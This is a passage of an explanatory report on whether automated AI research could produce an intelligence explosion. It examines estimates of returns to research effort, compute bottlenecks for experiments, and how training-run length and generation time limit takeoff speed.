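In steady growth, *r* is the number of times the technology doubles for each doubling of research effort. When effort doubles, *E*^λ rises by a factor of 2^λ, and the growth rate stays the same only if *A*^β rises by the same factor, which requires *A* to double λ/β times. Researchers can estimate *r* from past progress made by human researchers.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) studied a range of industries, products and firms in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They found that research effort was rising substantially almost everywhere, while progress per researcher was falling sharply. For example, keeping computer chip density doubling at its regular pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

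Returns to chip research were high despite the 18-fold increase in effort, which is a little over four doublings. If density doubled every two years for forty years, it doubled about twenty times, which makes *r* nearly 5. Forethought cites estimates of about 7 for computing hardware in general and 5 for recent graphics chips, though it suspects both may be somewhat high. If chip designers had been AI programs whose numbers doubled with every doubling of density, chip progress would have accelerated sharply.

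The American economy as a whole gives a much lower figure. Its productivity grew by about 1.4 per cent a year from 1948 to 2014, while research effort grew by about 5 per cent. Dividing the first by the second gives an *r* of about 0.27, and Bloom and colleagues estimate 0.32. But when Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) refitted the same figures in *Estimating Idea Production*, they could not reject the hypothesis that research effort had no effect on productivity. Effort and productivity rose so closely together that the 67 years of data were about as informative about λ and β individually as three independent observations would be.

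Human history is a more hopeful precedent. Davidson and colleagues point out that the world's population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and that the next four doublings took about 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. More people produced more ideas, which improved food production and so supported more people. Population growth has since slowed, partly because richer families chose to have fewer children. The loop depended on people turning extra output into a larger population, just as an AI company would need to keep turning better software into more research.

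### Estimates for software

Erdil and colleagues estimated *r* for five kinds of software. The ranges for four of them are 90 per cent intervals, meaning that, under the analysis, the true value has a 90 per cent probability of lying inside.

| Field | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | Standard error of 0.15 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed constraints) | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
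| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs that test whether logical conditions can all hold) | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

The chess estimate has by far the best data. Stockfish, a leading chess program, is open source, and volunteers test proposed changes to it on a shared network of computers. Erdil and colleagues measured research effort by the number of tests per day. They measured output by converting each version's Elo gain into the increase in computing speed that would have produced the same gain. This gave them about 255 observations between 2013 and 2024. The series includes a jump in 2020, when the developers added a small neural network to judge positions.

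In that period Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and the number of tests by 23 per cent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an *r* of 2.4, almost three times the value from the full analysis. This short cut works well when both quantities grow steadily or when λ is large, but in chess λ was only about 0.4. The gap is a good reason to distrust other estimates made by dividing growth rates. Forethought, for example, gets an *r* of about 4 for algorithms in general by dividing a 28 per cent yearly improvement by 7 per cent growth in the number of programmers and computer science graduates. It advises particular caution about that figure.

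A field with an *r* of 0.83 would not sustain an explosion, but its progress would slow very gradually. With the fitted values of λ and β for chess, each doubling under full automation would take only about 6 per cent longer than the one before. A laboratory that started at ten times the old pace could keep most of that speed through several doublings.

For each of the other four fields, Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of software progress and a count of the people publishing on the subject. They started with a deliberately vague assumption, centred on an *r* of 1 with a 90 per cent range from 0.03 to 37, and updated it with that single observation. This narrows the range considerably, but the results still depend on the starting assumptions, and one observation can't show whether the equation fits the field.

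Epoch AI, in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, puts more weight on chess because the data are better, and treats the result as weak evidence against an explosion. Forethought gives chess less weight because the best AI systems work so differently from chess programs. Both positions are reasonable, because the chess estimate is precise but comes from a distant field, and the estimates for the relevant fields are very imprecise.

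Ho and Whitfill later applied the same method to three fields of AI, using the number of papers to measure effort. Their central estimates of *r* range from 1.2 to 1.9. According to Chan and colleagues, the 90 per cent intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. The last interval, which starts just above 1, is for language models, the field closest to the systems that might automate AI research.

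Paper counts are a poor measure of research at a company that publishes only some of its work, so Ho and Whitfill also estimated *r* from OpenAI's growth since late 2022. Its staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on compute about 3.7-fold. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending, and assumed that algorithmic efficiency grew threefold a year, which implies an *r* of about 0.96. If efficiency grew sixfold instead, as a more recent estimate suggests, *r* would be about 1.6. Uncertainty about how fast algorithms have improved is therefore enough by itself to move the estimate across the threshold.

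### How the estimates could be wrong

The most worrying bias comes from compute, which grew rapidly over the same years as research effort. Suppose a field's researchers and compute both doubled, and its software efficiency doubled 1.4 times. If we attribute all of the improvement to the researchers, *r* is 1.4. If half of it came from having more compute, *r* for the researchers alone is 0.7, and progress from an automated research loop on a fixed stock of chips would slow down.

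Growth in compute probably explains some of the past progress in software. Epoch AI notes that hardware and software have historically improved at similar rates, possibly because better hardware lets researchers explore more complex algorithms. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* (2025), reports that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and confirm. Forethought adds that each new scale of hardware may have made new easy discoveries possible, and that these would run out if the hardware stopped growing. Allowing for fixed hardware lowered Forethought's best guess for *r* from between 1 and 4 to between 0.5 and 2. It is also unclear how much a shortage of chips for experiments would slow research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, got divergent answers from two versions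 of one model.

Other errors make the estimates too low. Most estimates cover only the efficiency of the main training run and leave out later improvements, such as fine-tuning a model or giving it better tools. Forethought thinks that including these could raise *r* by up to a factor of two, and that new capabilities could raise it by about as much again. Those factors are guesses, but it would be surprising if the true adjustment were zero, since much of the recent progress in AI has come from improvements made after the main training run.

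Errors in counting researchers can bias the estimate of *r* in either direction. Language models use ideas from computer vision, so a count of language papers misses some of the effort behind them. If the missing fields grew more slowly than the counted one, total effort also grew more slowly than the count suggests, and the true *r* is higher. It is lower if they grew faster. Counts based on AI companies leave out academic research, which Ho and Whitfill think probably grew more slowly, so the true *r* would be higher than those counts suggest.

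The condition that *r* must exceed 1 also assumes that the AI workforce grows in proportion to *A*. This holds exactly if *A* measures how efficiently an AI system runs, since halving the compute each copy needs doubles the number of copies. But the estimates for AI mostly measure how efficiently a developer can train a system. More efficient training leads to a smarter system, not more copies, and nobody knows how many extra researchers a smarter system is worth.

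Suppose each doubling of *A* doubles the effective workforce *m* times. The loop then accelerates if *m* × *r* exceeds 1, so an *r* of 1.4 is too low if *m* is 0.5, but an *r* of 0.6 is high enough if *m* is 2. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that doubling the size of a training run yields one to two doublings in what a model gets out of each operation, which would put *m* between 1 and 2. If that estimate is right, the published values of *r* understate the strength of the loop. The estimate is rough, though, and the relation could change once AI systems are better than any human researcher.

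Even correct estimates might not apply to a takeoff. Economists developed the equation for inputs that grow by a few per cent a year, but an automated laboratory's workforce might grow a hundredfold in months. Returns must also fall eventually, because there is a limit to what a fixed set of chips can do. Forethought sees no reason to expect that limit to lie just above human level. It notes that the first AI systems able to automate AI research will probably use far more computation in training than a human brain uses from birth to adulthood, so there should be considerable room for more efficient learning. It also argues that *r* is more likely to be above 1 if automation comes soon, before people have made most of the easy discoveries.

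Davidson and colleagues conclude that *r* for software is around 1, possibly slightly higher, and give about even odds that software alone can sustain acceleration. They also cite Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Even odds seem about right because so many of the adjustments are guesses. The historical data alone don't justify confidence that *r* is above or below 1.

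Feedback through hardware would make acceleration more likely. Davidson and colleagues put the probability of acceleration at about 75 per cent if AI also designs better chips, and at about 90 per cent if AI and robots build the chips as well. In their model, the returns from each feedback loop add up, so two loops that would fade separately can accelerate together. But chip factories take years to build, and this kind of acceleration would probably be too slow at first to produce a takeoff within months.

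### Feedback that switches on gradually

The examples so far begin on the day AI takes over all research. In practice AI will take over the work by degrees. Martin's *Modelling Continuous Progress* (2020) adds this to the older model from Bostrom's book. In Martin's version, the growth rate of AI's intelligence *I* is:

growth rate of *I* = *c* + *s* × *f*(*I*) × *I*

The constant *c* is the contribution of human researchers. The function *f*(*I*) is the fraction of its ability that an AI can use to improve itself. It rises from near 0 to near 1 along an S-shaped curve, with its midpoint at the level Martin identifies with AGI. The parameter *d* controls how steep this curve is. If *d* is infinite, feedback switches on all at once at AGI. The parameter *s* is the strength of the feedback once it is on.

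The table compares the two kinds of switch when *c* and *s* are both 1 and AGI is at an intelligence of 4. For the gradual switch, *d* is also 1.

| Intelligence | Growth rate with a gradual switch | Growth rate with a sudden switch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.0 | Jumps from 1 to 5 |
| 5 | 4.7 | 6 |
| 6 | 6.3 | 7 |

The gradual switch smooths the bend in the curve and makes AGI arrive earlier. In one set of Martin's simulations, AGI arrived after about 1.5 units of time with a gradual switch and after more than 2 with a sudden one.

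Martin also timed each doubling, scaling the results so that the starting pace matched today's world economy, which he called an "irresponsible assumption". With a gradual switch, the economy doubled in 9 years, then in 4, then in about 1. With a sudden switch, it doubled twice at the starting pace of 23 years, then in about a year. Only the first path passes Christiano's test for a slow takeoff. Martin had to set *s* fairly high, as well as make the feedback gradual, to produce this contrast.

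A low *d* gives more warning, while *s* affects how fast progress becomes once the feedback is on. When Martin set *s* to 0.1, takeoff was much slower even with a fairly abrupt switch. When *s* was high, most of the gradual scenarios still ended in a steep climb. In the post's comments, he called this a "practical discontinuity", in which a single project's progress is continuous but appears sudden and explosive to outsiders.

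The model's most dramatic feature is an assumption, though. Once feedback is fully on, the growth rate rises in proportion to intelligence, so each doubling eventually takes half as long as the last. This corresponds to λ − β = 1 in the growth equation. Chan and colleagues' example uses 0.39, which would make the final climb gentler. If *r* were below 1, a gradual switch would instead make research speed up while AI took over the work and slow down afterwards. Some of the progress in the burst illustrated earlier would then come before full automation, and the burst's peak speed would be lower.

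## Whether experiments run short of compute

The growth equation assumes that once AI does all the research, effort rises with the number of AI researchers. But those researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and more efficient software doesn't add chips. If most ideas fail and only an experiment can show which ones, the extra researchers may mostly lengthen the wait to run experiments.

A shortage of compute for experiments is probably the strongest objection to a takeoff based on software alone. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues against this objection but states it well. Plentiful AI labour could speed up research at first by getting more out of each experiment, but that gain has a limit. Ideas also keep getting harder to find, so each improvement takes more experiments than the last. Once the laboratory is using its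 chips as well as it can, progress slows.

### How far labour can replace chips

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. If labour becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to compute, a cost-minimising company raises its ratio of compute to labour by σ per cent. A high σ means the company can do the same research with many mixes of the two. If σ is zero, every experiment needs a fixed amount of labour, and researchers beyond that amount add nothing.

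Economists usually combine the two inputs with this formula:

*F* = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

*F* is research effort, *K* is experiment compute and *L* is labour. Because the weights are equal, a 1 per cent increase in either input at the start adds the same amount to *F*. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of *K* × *L*. The table shows what happens when *K* stays at 1 and *L* grows from 1.

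| How well labour replaces compute | σ | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily | 2 | 30 | Unlimited |
| Moderately | 1 | 10 | Unlimited |
| Rather poorly | 0.83 | 6.0 | 32 |
| Poorly | 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| Very poorly | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Not at all | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, is below 1, adding researchers without adding compute can speed up research only to a limit. Epoch AI once cited an estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing and argued that a bottleneck of that strength would stop a software explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. According to Forethought, estimates from across the economy imply limits of between 2 and 100 times today's speed.

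Forethought doubts that these figures apply to AI research. In studies of σ, the ratio of labour to machinery often changes by a factor of about two, whereas a takeoff would change it by a factor of thousands. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because companies reorganise their work around whichever input is plentiful. And the studies cover the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Forethought guesses that σ lies between 0.83 and 1, mainly because it finds a ceiling below ten times today's speed implausible. This is a judgement, since nobody has measured what superhuman researchers could do with today's chips.

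If the guess is right, the compute shortage matters little at first. A hundredfold rise in labour raises effort sixfold if σ is 0.83 and tenfold if σ is 1. A 100,000-fold rise in labour raises effort 20-fold and 316-fold, respectively.

Whitfill and Wu work out how σ changes the condition for a self-sustaining loop. If σ is above 1, the loop accelerates when *r* is above 1, as before. If σ is exactly 1, *r* multiplied by labour's weight in the formula must exceed 1. If σ is below 1, effort eventually stops rising, so progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find. But if ideas did get easier to find, a fixed team of human researchers would also produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. A fading burst like the one described earlier could still be a hard takeoff when σ is below 1.

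### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the choices AI companies made between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each company buys the cheapest mix of labour and compute that gets its research done, so they could infer σ from how the mix changed when prices changed.

Their data consist of 27 yearly observations across OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Headcounts come from PitchBook, a business database, and compute prices from the cost of renting chips. Some of the wages come from DeepMind's and OpenAI's financial accounts, and most of the rest from job advertisements and salary websites. Experiment compute was the hardest to find. Whitfill and Wu divided estimates of each company's training compute by three, because the news outlet The Information had reported that ratio for OpenAI in 2024.

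They then fitted two versions of the model. One uses total experiment compute. The other uses the number of experiments a company could run at or near the size of its largest training runs, on the theory that researchers need bigger experiments as models grow.

| Data or method | σ using total experiment compute | σ using near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
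| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

By the first measure, labour can easily replace compute. By the second, it can't replace compute at all. (A negative σ is impossible in the theory, but none of the negative values is clearly different from zero.)

An invented example shows how the same history can support both conclusions. Suppose wages double while the price of compute halves, so labour becomes four times as expensive relative to compute. The company responds by giving each researcher ten times as much compute. This shift towards compute implies a σ of about 1.7. Now suppose that frontier training runs also grew tenfold. An experiment of a given size relative to the frontier then costs five times as much as before, while wages have only doubled, so experiments have become more expensive relative to labour.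 The company still runs as many experiments per researcher as before, which implies a σ of zero.

Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two versions. The version that uses total compute rests on better data, but if it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the calculation shouldn't have changed the answer. They describe the results as qualitatively similar in every test, although one of the tests gives 0.89 for the first estimate, just below the threshold of 1.

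The second estimate has a more serious problem. If experiment compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, so the data can't show a company running fewer of them as each one requires more compute. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed a lot, and it did change soon after their data end. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, while its projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

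They also warn that the data cover only four companies, that headcounts include staff who do no research, and that the model treats all researchers as equally good. These are good reasons not to treat either number as a measurement of σ, but the estimates do show that the answer depends on whether experiments have to grow with the frontier.

### When better algorithms don't buy more experiments

More efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, which seems to remove the shortage. Suppose a laboratory has 100 units of compute for experiments, its frontier training run also takes 100 units, and a useful experiment takes 1 per cent as much as the frontier run. The laboratory can run 100 experiments. If algorithmic efficiency doubles, each of those experiments needs half as much compute, so the laboratory can run 200.

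But better algorithms also move the frontier. The same 100 units of training compute now produce a model that would have needed 200 units before. An experiment at 1 per cent of the new frontier needs twice as much effective compute as the old one did, but it still takes one unit of actual compute. The laboratory can therefore run 100 experiments, as before. Better algorithms increase that number only if researchers can learn what they need from experiments that are ever smaller relative to the frontier.

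Forethought replies that the world's supply of AI chips has grown more slowly than the size of frontier training runs over the past ten years. The number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has therefore fallen, but algorithmic progress didn't slow. This is decent evidence against a strict bottleneck, but leading developers have taken a growing share of the world's chips, so the number of experiments each could run may not have fallen much.

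### A threefold cut in returns

Ho and Whitfill's calculation shows how much even a moderate shortage could matter. They assumed a σ of 1 and estimated the weight of each input from what laboratories spend on it. A company that spends sensibly gets as much research from the last dollar it spends on chips as from the last dollar it spends on staff. If two-thirds of the money goes on compute, 1 per cent more compute therefore adds twice as much research effort as 1 per cent more labour. Ho and Whitfill estimated compute's share at 59 to 75 per cent and used 67.

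With those weights, doubling the AI workforce on a fixed stock of chips raises research effort by only 26 per cent, and the returns to research effort fall by two-thirds. Their central estimates for three fields of AI drop from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6, and the estimate based on OpenAI's growth drops from 0.96 to 0.32. For the loop to accelerate, *r* would have to be above 3 before the cut. Of their three ranges, only the one for language models, which ends at 3.2, includes values that high.

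The cut is this large only if experiments still need as much compute as algorithms improve. If each doubling of algorithmic efficiency also doubled the number of useful experiments, both inputs would grow together and there would be no cut. Between these extremes, with an *r* of 1.4, the loop accelerates if each doubling of efficiency allows about 50 per cent more useful experiments on the same chips.

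The cut also makes the initial speed-up smaller. In the earlier illustration of a fading burst, a tenfold speed-up required 27 times as much effort. If labour has a weight of one-third, that takes about 19,000 times as much labour, so a laboratory with 2,000 researchers would need the equivalent of 39 million. Chan and colleagues estimated that OpenAI could run between 2 million and 200 million AI researchers, so a tenfold initial speed-up is possible but far from certain.

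### Ways around the shortage

Researchers can save compute by experimenting on small models and extrapolating to larger ones. OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute, as Forethought noted in its earlier report. Those predictions covered how one design would behave as it grew. Josephson found that the most valuable improvements take the most compute to confirm, which suggests that it is harder to predict whether a new idea will still beat the old one at full size.

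Running experiments at a fixed fraction of the frontier run's size isn't enough to sustain acceleration. If researchers can learn from runs a thousandth the size of the frontier run, they can do a thousand times as many experiments, but that number doesn't keep growing. In Whitfill and Wu's model, this leaves the condition for an explosion unchanged. Experiments would have to keep shrinking relative to the frontier run, and one successful forecast from 2023 is little evidence about whether they can.

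AI systems doing research could also choose and run experiments better. They might catch bugs before starting a run, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and compare each result with everything the laboratory has tried. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would go six times as fast if a company's researchers were all as good as its best one rather than its median one. The gain could be that large, but eight people's guesses are weak evidence for it.

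Some research needs little compute, such as writing better prompts or building software that lets a model use tools. Forethought reports that single innovations of this type often improve performance in a particular area as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and occasionally as much as a hundredfold increase. If chips were scarce, laboratories would put more of their AI labour into such work, and they need only one route that works. This is a good reason to think σ is higher for AI research than for a factory. But reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the recent improvement in models after their main training run, now takes a great deal of compute.

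Taking all this into account, the 2025 Forethought note on compute bottlenecks gave a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware, and a range that wide seems right.

### Where laboratories' chips go

AI companies use most of their research and development compute for work other than training the models they release. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared three companies. They took the figures for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, from documents the companies published when they listed on the stock exchange.

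| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Besides experiments, the remainder includes generating synthetic training data and training models that the companies never released. The shares are also based on spending, and experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so experiments account for a smaller share of the calculations than of the cost.

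These figures differ greatly from the ratio in Whitfill and Wu's data, in which training gets three times as much compute as research. The two probably define training differently. Epoch AI traces OpenAI's total to reports of $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research spread over several years, and notes that nobody outside the company knows how it separates training from research. An error in the ratio wouldn't bias the estimates of σ if the ratio stayed constant.

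Much less is known about how much compute goes to AI research labour. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reported that the share of the company's research compute used to run coding agents for its staff had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started below 1 per cent, since it can't exceed 100, but Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for its level at any company. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that an automated laboratory will use only 5 to 10 per cent of its compute to run AI researchers and 35 per cent for their experiments. If that is roughly right, a laboratory could run many more AI researchers but would choose not to, because the chips would be more useful for experiments.

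Chips already seem to be scarce at OpenAI. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) describes compute as a limit on progress that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. In August 2026 the company restricted work on Astra, then its most advanced model, for security reasons. Over the following week the compute going to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent, but researchers moved other work onto the free chips, which offset about 85 per cent of the drop. They evidently had other experiments waiting. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record that month, though OpenAI notes that its supply of compute had grown significantly. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025, but an AI workforce could grow much faster than that.

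### Testing it directly

Data on company spending can't settle whether experiments run short of compute, because wages, chip prices and the size of training runs all changed together. Ho and Whitfill proposed randomly assigning researchers different compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. They also suggested testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials of their own. Cunningham and colleagues would like laboratories to give some teams more researchers, some more compute and some both.

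Such a trial would have to change the inputs a lot. In the formula with equal weights, doubling labour at fixed compute raises effort by 33 per cent if σ is 0.5, by 41 per cent if it is 1 and by 46 per cent if it is 2. Few trials could detect differences that small between research teams. Multiplying labour by a hundred raises effort to 2, 10 or 30 times its starting level for the same values of σ, and those differences would be easy to detect.

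A laboratory could run a trial with a hundred times as much labour by using AI agents, but not by hiring people. Cunningham and colleagues suggest AI labour as a cheaper substitute for human labour, and this would also test the kind of labour that matters in a takeoff. They also suggest an even cheaper method, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute or both. The answers would be guesses about small changes, so they would show which input is scarcer today but provide little evidence about σ.

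The nearest thing to such an experiment in 2026 is a study of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. METR (2026) used it to illustrate an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become more cost-effective than AI agents, and estimated that each further 1 per cent of improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. Because METR combines the costs of human time, AI tokens and experiment compute, its measure shows how far a budget goes, but not how well one input replaces another. The model is also too small to show whether experiments must grow as frontier models do.

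In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed a trial that randomised labour and compute among the data they wanted. A month later, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) modelled how AI labour replaces human labour and left the other roles of compute in research to future work.

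## How long each round of improvement takes

A laboratory with plenty of chips would still have to wait for its next model to finish training. The growth equation omits this wait because it treats progress as continuous, with every discovery immediately making the AI researchers more productive. In Chan and colleagues' example of an accelerating loop, the equation reaches infinity after about 19 months, and by month 17 a doubling takes two weeks. If a model takes three months to train, the AI researchers at work by then would be several doublings behind the laboratory's discoveries.

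Ord uses the term "generation time" for how long one round of AI improving AI takes, borrowing it from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. Suppose an AI system starts with a capability *A* of 1 and improves at a rate of *A*² per unit of time. The table compares continuous improvement with improvement in rounds, where the system works at its old level until each round ends.

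| Time | Continuous | Ten rounds per unit of time | One round per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.3 | 1 |
| 1.0 | Infinite | 6.1 | 2 |
| 1.5 | Undefined | About 16,000 | 2 |

The continuous equation overstates speed because it compounds every gain instantly. When improvement happens in rounds, capability in this model never becomes infinite, but it can still grow steeply. Even with one round per unit of time, it goes from 2 to 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million.

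### Faster than exponential, but not infinite

Growth is faster than exponential if each doubling takes less time than the one before. It is singular if capability passes every finite level before some definite date, giving the curve a vertical asymptote.

Growth is singular only if doubling times shrink fast enough for infinitely many doublings to fit into a finite time. If the first doubling takes a month and each later one takes half as long as the one before, they all fit into two months. If they instead take 1 month, 1/2 a month, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time has no limit, because the third and fourth doublings together take more than half a month, as do the next four, the next eight, and so on.

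The growth equation hides this difference because it makes the growth rate depend on a power of *A*, so any growth faster than exponential is singular, meaning it reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord gives a plausible alternative in which *A* is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of *A*, because researchers benefit a little from one another's work. Growth is then faster than exponential but never singular.

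Ord also gives the example of a measure of intelligence that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. If the pattern continued, the measure would be about 6 times its starting value after six months and 310 times after a year. That would be alarming but not singular, since each month adds only a finite amount. He concludes that no measurement over a limited period can show whether growth is singular, because that depends on the whole future path.

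### When infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time

Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described a simple route to singular growth in 1985. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years, and AI takes over the research that keeps it doubling. After the first doubling, the AI researchers run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year. The one after that takes half a year, and so on:

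2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Computing speed becomes infinite after four years because infinitely many rounds fit into that time. No round does more than double the speed.

Ord turns this observation into a theorem. Let *T*ₙ be the time the *n*th round takes and Δ*A*ₙ the capability it adds. Capability becomes infinite in a finite time if and only if two conditions hold:

- Σ*T*ₙ is finite, so infinitely many rounds fit into a limited time.
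- ΣΔ*A*ₙ is infinite, so the gains add up without limit.

Both conditions are necessary. A finite number of finite gains can't add up to infinity, and neither can infinitely many gains if their total approaches a ceiling. Together they are sufficient, because capability then passes every finite level before the total time runs out. Larger gains per round can't make up for rounds that shorten too slowly.

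Two of Ord's examples show how sharp the boundary is between singular and non-singular growth. In the first, the *n*th round takes 1/*n* months and multiplies capability by 2^*A*, where *A* is current capability. This growth isn't singular, but a system that starts at 1 reaches a number with 620 digits in about two months. In the second, the *n*th round takes 1/*n*^1.01 months and adds only 1/*n*. This growth is singular, reaching infinity after about 101 months, but after a million rounds and 13 months capability has risen by only about 14 units. Whether growth is singular is therefore a poor guide to whether a takeoff is fast, since a hard takeoff requires only a few months of very steep growth.

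Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation time can get arbitrarily close to zero. A minimum generation time would rule out a vertical asymptote but still allow very rapid growth. If no round in Solomonoff's example can take less than three months, the first four doublings still take 3.75 years, and every later one takes three months. After four years, computing speed is 32 times its starting level instead of infinite. It then grows 16-fold a year, compared with 1.4-fold before AI took over the research.

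### How long a round takes today

The feedback loops in AI development run at very different speeds. Ord's examples range from decades, for a successor to the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, to seconds, for a change to a model's scaffold, the software around the model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. The fastest loops usually make the smallest changes. An agent could redesign its own scaffold many times in an hour, but the model inside would stay the same, so Ord expects the gains to run out quickly.

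Pretraining is probably the most important slow step in improving AI software. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more, and that there is no direct evidence on how much such delays would limit progress. Post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, has traditionally been much shorter. A company can also repeat it on the same pretrained model, so some rounds of improvement don't need new pretraining. Forethought noted in 2025 that post-training was becoming longer and more important, which makes it a slower but better source of new abilities.

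Pretraining runs have been getting longer, but they would probably get shorter in a takeoff. The reasoning behind Epoch AI's limit of about nine months explains why. A company that starts a run later can use better algorithms and chips, so beyond a certain length it gets a better model by waiting and training for less time. If algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year and the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold, the longest worthwhile run is:

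1 / (ln 3 + ln 1.35) ≈ 0.72 years, or 8.6 months

This matches Epoch AI's central estimate. If software progress became ten times as fast, the same formula would give a training run of about one month. A company would have a strong reason to keep its runs that short, but the formula doesn't predict how good a model trained in a month could be.

Generation time also affects how smooth a takeoff is. If algorithmic efficiency doubled every two weeks and each new model took three months to train, each model's algorithms would be nearly a hundred times as efficient as its predecessor's. With one-month rounds, they would be four to five times as efficient. Slow training would therefore delay a takeoff but make its steps larger, unless post-training improved models between rounds. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times for both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

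### Whether retraining blocks acceleration

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, examines how much long training runs would slow a takeoff. It starts from a loop in which software has to double about five times before software research goes twice as fast. To double the overall pace, a lab must also halve its training time. It can do so with one more doubling of training efficiency, used to train an equally good model with half the compute instead of a better model with the same compute.

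With retraining, the overall pace doubles after six doublings of software instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer. The proportional delay is much larger if the feedback loop is very strong. If one doubling of software were enough to double research speed without retraining, two would be needed with it.

A laboratory can divide a large efficiency gain between shorter runs and better models. In Forethought's example, a laboratory that improves training efficiency 30-fold could cut a two-month run to 20 days and still have a tenfold gain left for making the model more capable.

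The note also includes a spreadsheet model that starts when AI has just automated all AI research, with software progress already about ten times as fast as in 2025. The table shows how many months the model takes to reach infinite capability, which Forethought uses as a stand-in for some real limit.

| Software doublings needed to double research speed | No retraining | Retraining, first run took 30 days | Retraining, first run took 100 days |
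|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

In the spreadsheet, retraining makes the takeoff two to three and a half times as long, a far greater delay than 20 per cent. The estimates differ because the spreadsheet assumes that full automation comes suddenly, when training runs are still at their old length. The 20 per cent figure assumes that laboratories have been shortening their runs as research sped up. Retraining is therefore less of a bottleneck if full automation arrives gradually, as the view that takeoff will be fast but continuous predicts.

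Forethought concludes that a software intelligence explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months unless training runs get shorter first, or other improvements, such as more efficient running and better post-training, contribute a great deal. That seems reasonable, but the spreadsheet is based on optimistic assumptions. It assumes that the laboratory can keep adding to one long training run, whereas starting again from scratch would be slower, and that training time can shrink towards zero, which Ord's floor on generation time would prevent.

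### How many researchers can work at once

In the growth equation, adding AI researchers always speeds up progress, however many there already are. With a λ of 0.5, a million times as many researchers make progress a thousand times as fast. Running more of them in parallel might therefore seem to make up for slow rounds.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that adding researchers can't shorten a round of improvement without limit. He imagines trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, build them and test them, probably several times over.

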